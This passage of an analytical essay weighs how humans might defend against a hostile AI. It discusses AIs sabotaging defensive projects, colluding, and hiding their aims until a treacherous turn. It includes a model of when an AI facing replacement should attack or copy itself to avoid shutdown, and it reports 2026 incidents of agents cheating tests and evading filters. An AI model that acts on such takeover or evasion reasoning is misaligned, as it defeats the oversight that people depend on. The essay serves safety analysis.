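The rapid turnover in which company leads is still some evidence that none has had a huge hidden lead so far. A company with a far better model would lose a lot of money by keeping it unreleased while competitors overtook its public one. But this is little reassurance if the AI is also hiding its progress from the company.

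Kokotajlo also thinks the extra work of making an AI trustworthy would set a careful company back by more than three months. That delay would put a loyal AI outside his more hopeful range, even if its developers had started level with everyone else.

### Defences that the AI could spoil

The main objection to Buterin is that the defenders' AIs might not be loyal to them. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher commenting in Kokotajlo's thread, pointed out that in *AI 2027* all the defensive technology would come from AI, and all the best AIs belong to one coalition. If air filters or vaccines threatened the takeover, the AIs could fail to invent them or supply bad ones.

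Davidson replied that an AI would struggle to do this without being caught. People could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for another 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, people would have reason to suspect the AI of holding back and could train it to stop. Davidson admitted that OpenBrain, the company in the story, probably wouldn't go to so much trouble.

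Kokotajlo answered with a comparison to OpenAI. Outside experts could list the ten best ways to stop the company from gaining unaccountable power, and OpenAI might well be doing none of them. Yet the public hasn't concluded that the company is evil, because people disagree about what it should be doing. Similarly, the AIs could run many showy defensive projects and neglect only the few that would stop the AIs themselves. Some employees would suspect this but couldn't persuade enough of the others.

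Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, thought the comparison understated the employees' power. He argued that OpenAI would probably respond if the US government and most of civil society demanded a change, and that a whole company giving orders to its own AI is closer to that situation than to a few charities complaining. Kokotajlo agreed in the case of a company that distrusted its AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted it and worried about China instead. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether the people in charge would become suspicious in time.

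Davidson's test seems worth running, but it can reveal only ideas that humans are able to have. If an AI hides three good ideas, and the experts have a one-in-five chance of thinking of each, they will find at least one about half the time. An honest AI would miss some good ideas too, so one omission is only weak evidence that an AI is hiding something.

Using AIs from several companies would help if the AIs' faults were independent. With five AIs that each had a 30 per cent chance of being disloyal, the chance that all five were disloyal would be only 0.24 per cent. But if they were so alike that they were either all loyal or all disloyal, that chance would still be 30 per cent. Demski fears that AIs from even hundreds of companies would be nearly this alike, because the companies would train them with similar methods on similar data. Davidson is more hopeful that if just one company makes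 its AI loyal, that AI could help everyone else, which is a reason not to merge all the companies into one project.

### When AIs accuse each other

A disloyal AI might not side with the other disloyal ones. GideonF, a commenter in Kokotajlo's thread, suggested that one of three hostile AIs could offer to defeat the other two in return for, say, 80 per cent of all future resources, since an equal split among the three would give it only a third. Davidson added that a single defector could expose the whole plot.

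Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thinks such a bargain would be worthless, because people couldn't check the AI's promises or make it keep them. Any tool it gave them for checking would be subtly defective. Even with a mathematical proof, the AI might exploit a bug in the proof-checking software or mislead people about what the proof showed.

Davidson thinks people have some advantages as bargaining partners. People have courts and contracts, while conspirators who are already breaking the law have less reason to trust each other. Not all of humanity would have to agree to a deal, since an AI that cared little about extra resources might accept what a few people could offer. Finnveden replied that the AIs could arrange for each of them to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. He also thought it less than 50 per cent likely that humans would credibly offer AIs a large share of the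 future, even if doing so would prevent a takeover.

People would also have to work out which AI was telling the truth, because a disloyal AI could accuse a loyal one first. Some researchers hope to solve this with debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge and each points out the other's mistakes. Finnveden expects this to stop working once AIs reach some level of ability. The dispute might depend on facts that the AIs know and people can't check, or on an argument so long and complicated that nobody can show the judge where it goes wrong.

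Davidson hopes for simpler evidence, such as records showing that an AI tried to copy itself out of the company, or experiments showing that it knew the right answer and withheld it. He recognises that a careful plotter would choose a plan too complicated to expose this way, but it would at least have to give up its simpler plans.

People could probably judge an accusation about a stolen file much better than one about a hidden weakness in a vaccine. They would therefore have a reasonable chance of catching an AI that broke a rule, as long as it hadn't altered the records, but a poor chance of catching one that gave them slightly bad advice.

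### Drexler's separate systems

Eric Drexler, whose ideas about nanotechnology appear in many takeover stories, thinks people can design AI systems that don't collude. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he criticised the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals, and proposed thinking of it as a collection of services that each do a particular job.

Soares objected that dividing AI up in this way would fail because either the pieces would be too limited to matter, or one of them would contain a general intelligence with all the usual dangers. Drexler replied that his argument about collusion doesn't require limited intelligence, and that each system can be as clever as its job demands.

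*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues that defenders could rely on AI systems of their own only if those systems differed in their abilities, knowledge, situations, objectives and roles. One AI might design a vaccine, another might look for faults in the design and a third might test samples, with none of them knowing who had done the other work. People could also rerun an AI from a saved state many times, with slightly different messages, to see whether it ever accepted an invitation to cheat. An AI that couldn't tell a real invitation from a test would risk being caught if it accepted.

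This would make collusion harder, but two clever systems that can send each other long messages might still find a way to cooperate. Drexler's plan seems safer with many systems that pass on only short, standard answers. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were also supposed to be working separately, although they were far less varied than the systems Drexler has in mind. The plan also takes discipline, since companies have mostly built general models so far because customers like having one system that does everything.

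### A balance of power without people

Perhaps AIs loyal to no one would still keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies on Cold Takes that the AIs' total numbers and resources are what matter, but his argument works only if the AIs coordinate.

Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to form a natural coalition that leaves people out. They might inspect each other's code or jointly build a new system that they all trust. The balance of power would then be among the AIs alone. One reply is that prosecutors and defence lawyers also share a language that their clients barely follow, and see more of each other than of any client, yet the courts mostly work. But judges and professional bodies can punish lawyers who cheat their clients, and people would need comparable power over the AIs.

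The AI safety researcher known as davidad hopes that the loyal AIs will form the coalition instead. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he expects good AIs to be good in the same way and rogue AIs to go wrong in different ways. The good ones could then use formal proofs to establish trust and act together against the rogues. This is almost the opposite of Demski's fear that similar training will produce similar faults. If one training method gave a whole generation of AIs the same bad goal, the rogues could cooperate just as easily.

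### What the defenders may do

Even a loyal and brilliant AI might know how to stop an attack but not be allowed to do it, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in his 2022 essay "What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?" An AI that works for people has to respect the law, get consent from the owners of whatever it touches and stay within what the public will accept, while an AI outside human control can steal money, break into computers and blackmail officials. If the surest way to stop a rogue AI were to search or disable computers all over the world, most owners would refuse, and foreign governments might treat the attempt as an act of war.

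Defenders have already faced this problem in computer security. In March 2021 Microsoft announced that attackers were exploiting flaws in its email server software. The attackers left hidden back doors on many servers. About five weeks later, a court let the FBI delete back doors from hundreds of American machines without asking the owners first. The FBI didn't repair the underlying flaws, and the court had no authority over machines abroad.

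There are good reasons for such limits. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that broke into Windows computers, deleted a harmful worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. It produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including the US Navy's. An AI that acted for people's benefit without their permission could make the same kind of mistake on a much larger scale.

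In a comment on *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Seth Herd calls nuclear weapons the biggest risk to defend against and recommends Byrnes's discussion of them. No government would let a company's AI take control of its missiles to keep them safe, but a hostile AI would not wait for permission to take control of them.

Obeying the law also gives defenders advantages. They can buy chips by the million, hire experts openly and borrow from banks. A government can order a power company to cut off a data centre, and most people will cooperate with officials they regard as legitimate. An attacker that depends on theft and lies has to hide its machines, and may lose its human helpers when they learn who they are working for. In a long, open contest, money, hardware and public support probably matter more than the freedom to break the law.

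Byrnes's argument is stronger for the period before an attack, when drastic precautions look unreasonable, and for an attack that is over before a court can meet. It is stronger still if the hostile AI works inside a trusted company, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*, because the attacker then also has the money, the hardware and the legitimacy.

### An ally as capable as the attacker

Christiano argued in 2019 that people with equally good AI and most of the world's resources could copy any strategy an attacker used to gain influence, and so keep their share of it. He listed several ways this could fail. One is Byrnes's asymmetry, since law-abiding defenders can't copy theft or blackmail. Copying also doesn't help against an attacker that only wants to destroy, because releasing a second virus wouldn't protect anyone from the first.

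Having more copies of their AI helps the defenders less than it seems to. If they own 95 per cent of the computing power, they can run 19 copies for each of the attacker's. But if they spread those copies evenly across 20 fields, an attacker that puts all its copies into one field slightly outnumbers them there. The defenders can move more copies to that field only after they discover that it is being attacked. People then have to build and distribute whatever the AI invents, and those steps accounted for most of the delay in the model of exposure.

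An equal ally therefore gives people a good chance if they notice the attack early and have prepared for it, but it doesn't save them from a first attack that nobody expected.

### A somewhat weaker ally

Running many copies of the weaker AI can make up for its lower ability, but only on problems that a copy has some chance of solving. If each copy has one chance in a thousand of solving a problem in a day, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of 5,000 copies working independently will solve it that day.

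A weaker AI is most useful to the defenders in tasks where extra intelligence soon stops helping, such as searching software for a limited number of flaws, planning the installation of air filters, or helping to keep submarines hidden. The attacker's greater ability gives it only a modest advantage in these tasks. But in the search for unknown weapons and protections against them, a small gap in ability could be decisive.

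The weaker AI may also be easier to trust. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027* who commented in Kokotajlo's thread, thinks it matters more whether people can test an AI's loyalty than whether they can build a loyal AI with human-level ability. He thinks a superintelligence could probably prevent people from learning how to test it, but an AI only somewhat better than humans might struggle to do so. People might therefore do better with a well-tested AI that was a few months behind than with the newest one, but only while a few months makes little difference in ability.

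### A strong ally that people don't trust

If the only AI that can match the attacker might itself be hostile, people can still use it for work they know how to check. They could accept mathematical proofs, software patches and designs that engineers can test, and refuse advice they would have to take on faith. A weaker AI that they trust could read everything the stronger one writes and pass anything odd to a human. Researchers call this approach AI control. Finnveden supports it, but he thinks that as AIs become more superhuman, it will be extremely hard to prevent every opportunity for collusion.

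Spot checks work well against widespread sabotage. If the AI spoils 5 countermeasures out of 100 and people thoroughly inspect 20 at random, they have a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one bad one, assuming they can recognise sabotage. If the AI spoils only one, the chance falls to 20 per cent. A clever saboteur would therefore do honest work on nearly everything and spoil only the countermeasure that mattered most. People could inspect the most important projects every time, but the AI may know better than they do which ones those are.

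## Whether there would be a long contest at all

People can invent a countermeasure to an attack only if they survive it and have time to study it. The British had months of night raids to learn about the German beams. If an AI's first hostile move were enough to win, people would have only the defences they had already built, such as air filters and offline backups.

### Why an AI might hide its aims

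Bostrom called this possibility the "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence*. While an AI with hostile aims is weak, it has good reason to behave well, because its developers would retrain it or shut it down if they knew its aims. People give it more access because of its good record, and it attacks only when it expects a single move to be enough to win.

Until that moment, a hostile AI that is waiting looks the same as a loyal one, so good behaviour is informative only to the extent that a hostile AI would be bad at hiding. Suppose people think there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI is hostile. If a hostile AI would never slip up, a year of good behaviour leaves the figure at 20 per cent. If it would have a 50 per cent chance of slipping up within a year, a clean year lowers the figure to 11 per cent.

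Current systems are not especially good at it, but training may be making them better. The introduction to Christiano's published lectures says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. We would expect this if developers can penalise only the cheating they catch.

The argument also depends on the AI hiding successfully from the start. If AI abilities grow gradually, some systems may be hostile enough to plot but too clumsy to conceal it, and people would catch them. Ord warns in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that a sudden jump in ability could deprive society of such warnings.

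### Why an AI might have to act early

Ord also gives a reason to expect warnings. An AI that knows its developer will replace it within months may have to rebel as soon as it has any chance of winning, because if it waits until victory is certain, a different AI will be in its place.

Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of taking over now and would have a 60 per cent chance in a year. Each month there is a chance r that its developer replaces it. If it plans to wait a year, its chance of both lasting that long and winning is

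0.6 × (1 − r)¹².

With r at 5 per cent, this comes to 32 per cent, so waiting is much better for the AI than attacking now. With r at 20 per cent, it comes to 4 per cent, so attacking immediately is better. Waiting is the better choice only when r is below about 14 per cent.

A real AI could reconsider every month. If its current chance of winning is p and rises by g each month, waiting one more month gives it a chance of (1 − r)(p + g). That is better than p only while

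p < g(1 − r)/r.

In the table, the AI starts with a 10 per cent chance of winning and gains five percentage points a month. It attacks as soon as waiting is no longer to its advantage.

| Monthly chance of replacement | Months it waits | Chance of winning when it attacks | Developer replaces it first | It attacks and wins | It attacks and fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 95% | 58% | 40% | 2% |
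| 10% | 7 | 45% | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| 20% | 2 | 20% | 36% | 13% | 51% |
| 33% | 0 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The last column shows the chance that people see a failed attack they can learn from. That chance is about even for an AI that expects to last five months on average, and close to zero for one that expects to last twenty. In the top row, developers replace the hostile AI more often than not, probably without finding out that it was hostile.

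These figures treat replacement as a total loss, which might be wrong. An AI loses little by waiting if its successor will have the same aims, and in *AI 2027* Agent-4 ensures this by designing its successor. An AI might also copy itself to other machines so that its developer can't replace it, or it might expect to be run again. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Promises like this make a desperate attack less likely, but they also make warnings rarer.

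Mistakes would also produce some early attacks. If many AIs are separately considering a takeover, the first to try will probably be one that badly overestimates its chances. It might not aim for complete control. An AI that expected its developer to delete it could sabotage power supplies or blackmail officials just to gain time. People would learn from a failed attack, but so would any more patient AI, which could see how people responded and what had given the first one away.

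Ord's argument seems sound as long as companies replace their models every few months and no model can choose its successor. It becomes much weaker once AIs do most of the work of training the next AI.

### Switching the AI off

People could win after a single failed attack by the AI if they then shut it down for good. An AI needs computers, the biggest of which are in data centres, and people control the power supply.

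"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that data centres are so vulnerable that rival states could deter each other from racing to superintelligence. If one state seemed close to succeeding, another could sabotage the project from inside, corrupt it with a cyberattack, or bomb the data centre or its power station. Large data centres are hard to hide and hard to protect from missiles. The paper recommends building them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

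This is encouraging if the AI still depends on a few large sites, but much less so if it has spread. If people have a 95 per cent chance of finding and disabling each site, independently, their chance of disabling all of them is 60 per cent with ten sites and 0.6 per cent with a hundred. A surviving copy would still need suitable machines, so people who disabled most of the sites might gain a lot of time.

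Developers have already managed the simplest kind of shutdown, in which a company owns the rogue model and knows which one it is. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* quotes an account that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told reporters after the Hugging Face attack that the company had permanently deactivated the model responsible.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks nobody will stop a clever AI by unplugging it. In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview, he calls for a cryptographic stop code that a model could not crack, disable or escape by copying itself. He also wants manufacturers to build permanent locks into chips, because nobody can prevent software from spreading. Old chips would not have the lock, so this would work only if people started years before they needed it.

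### RAND's study of global options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what could be done once an AI had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer, who led RAND's work on extinction, considers only methods that could have global reach and that the United States could use quickly and alone, so he leaves out cutting the power to particular data centres.

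The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out electronics on the ground. But only about 100,000 square kilometres directly below would receive more than three-quarters of the maximum field, so covering a tenth of the world's land at that strength would take about 150 explosions. The explosions would also have to be spaced out in time, because the atmosphere must recover after each one. A metal-clad building with no windows cuts the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may be well shielded this way. The pulses could therefore wreck the power grid but leave many of the computers intact. An AI with backups and shielded robots might then recover faster than people.

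Another option is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer thinks the United States could attempt in three ways:

- **Routes.** Networks constantly tell each other which addresses they can reach. If all the big backbone companies withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of the companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up routes through smaller networks.
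- **Names.** Twelve organisations run the root servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If they all shut down, most lookups would probably fail after a day, when stored copies expired. An AI could use the numerical addresses instead.
- **Cables.** The world has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private cables would remain.

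None of these would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied. People would have to do that separately and organise it without the internet.

The last option is to release other AI programs. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. He also describes a hunter-killer AI that would find the rogue AI and delete it. A hunter-killer might need so much independence to keep up with its target that people could no longer control it. Its major advantage would be that its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal whatever computing power it could.

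| Option | Likely effect on the AI | Damage to people |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Very uncertain, because buildings shield computers | Loss of power and communications over huge areas, and a serious risk that other countries retaliate |
| Internet shutdown | Slower copying and coordination, but no removal | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and other essential services |
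| Digital vermin | Less computing power, if they can adapt as fast as the AI | Infected machines, possibly with no way to stop the infection |
| Hunter-killer AI | Removal, if it is strong enough | A second AI that people might lose control of |

Vermeer considers the AI tools more promising but highly speculative, and concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable. He would combine them and keep the nuclear explosions as a last resort, though he thinks even a combination might fail.

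His results are bleak partly because of the limits he set. Governments that had agreed on plans beforehand could shut down many sites at the same time, which would do less harm than anything in the table. He also recommends this, along with preventing such a crisis.

### Who would order a shutdown

Officials would need to know who or what was attacking them before they shut down anything important. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a central need because the international response depended on it. For example, cutting off a foreign data centre is a very different decision if a foreign government might be behind the attack.

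Christiano gives other reasons why a shutdown is harder than it sounds. According to BetaKit, he said in his second lecture that it could be difficult to get enough people to agree, especially if the AI interfered with their efforts to coordinate. He also pointed out that people who stop using AI take a risk while their rivals keep using it. This last problem could arise even without a cunning AI, since an army that relied on AI to detect missiles would hesitate to switch it off if the neighbouring country hadn't done the same.

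A company would hesitate too. According to Mowshowitz's account of Christiano's November interview, if a much more capable AI took over a company's systems, the company might not be able to afford to undo the damage, or might not survive the attempt.

Theft would make stopping even harder. If somebody steals a dangerous model, they can keep running it after the company stops. The company then has to compete with someone who is probably less careful, which is a strong reason to start again. According to Patel, Christiano therefore thinks AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, they might see their models going wrong and be unable to slow down.

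Rival countries could try to agree on a shutdown, but each would want proof that the others had complied. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union solved this problem for nuclear bombers by cutting them in half with a huge circular saw, where the other side's spy planes could see the pieces. Ord says people think of ideas like this after working on a problem for a long time. Negotiators in the middle of an AI attack would have only hours or days, and it is harder to tell from the air that a data centre has stopped than that a bomber has been cut in half.

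### Losing control without an attack

People could also lose control gradually, without anything that looks like an attack. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. That dependence gives people power, because they can strike, bargain or refuse. As AI takes over their work, they lose this power, even if no AI is hostile.

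Competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI. A company that waits for human managers to approve each decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps slower human analysts may fear a rival that has replaced its own. Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce each other. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for laws that let them use more of it.

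If people handed over a tenth of their remaining decisions every year, after 20 years they would make only about 12 per cent of the decisions they used to make, even though nothing dramatic had happened in any single year.

Counter-invention wouldn't help here because nothing would trigger it. The countermeasure loop starts when someone notices an attack, but each of these steps is a purchase or a policy that somebody wanted. Even people who saw where it was leading would have no attack to counter. They could pass laws that reserved certain decisions for humans, but those laws would immediately reduce profits or slow services.

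One objection is that people would have years to reverse a slow change, and would still own the companies and have the vote. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these rights would stay effective once people were no longer needed. The British monarch can still legally refuse to approve a bill, but none has done so since 1708. Monarchs lost that power to other people, though, and over a very long time, so the comparison shows only that a legal right can become useless without anyone abolishing it.

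There may also be a point after which people can't regain control. They increasingly need AI to supervise other AI, and EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* argues that if they fall behind in supervising it, they lose the tools they were using to keep up. The loss of control would then persist. But better AI could also build better monitors, so the outcome depends on whether monitoring or evasion improves faster, and on whether the AI building them really helps.

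If people lost control slowly, there would be no open conflict, so we wouldn't learn who would win one. But if an AI turned hostile late in this process, people would already have handed over much of what they could have fought with.

### What the warnings of 2026 changed

The incidents of 2026 gave people some of the warnings that a perfectly patient AI would have withheld, though not quite the kind that Ord's argument predicts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, not to seize power before OpenAI replaced them.

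The companies responded by pausing some of their work. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" (August 2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its "Path to Astra" (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

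On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on website lookups and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

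These pauses are good evidence that warnings can make companies stop despite competition, even when stopping is expensive. They are weaker evidence that warnings lead to better defences, since the September agent escaped its restrictions only about three weeks after OpenAI resumed its largest run. That agent also got around a restriction on lookups, which is a small example of why Vermeer doubts that shutting down the root servers would contain a capable AI.

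Progress in AI didn't slow much either. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano said in November that data from Anthropic and METR were consistent with the pace of progress having roughly doubled over the previous 6 to 12 months, though in September Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling of its own research pace. Christiano also said that the leading companies' security was not strong enough to prevent theft, and that their risk assessment methods were probably too immature for them to notice problems in time.

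The companies also still decided themselves when to pause and resume. According to Mowshowitz, Altman told reporters that he was open to mandatory testing before release but that the "right version matters a lot". A pause at OpenAI also does not help hospitals patch their software faster.
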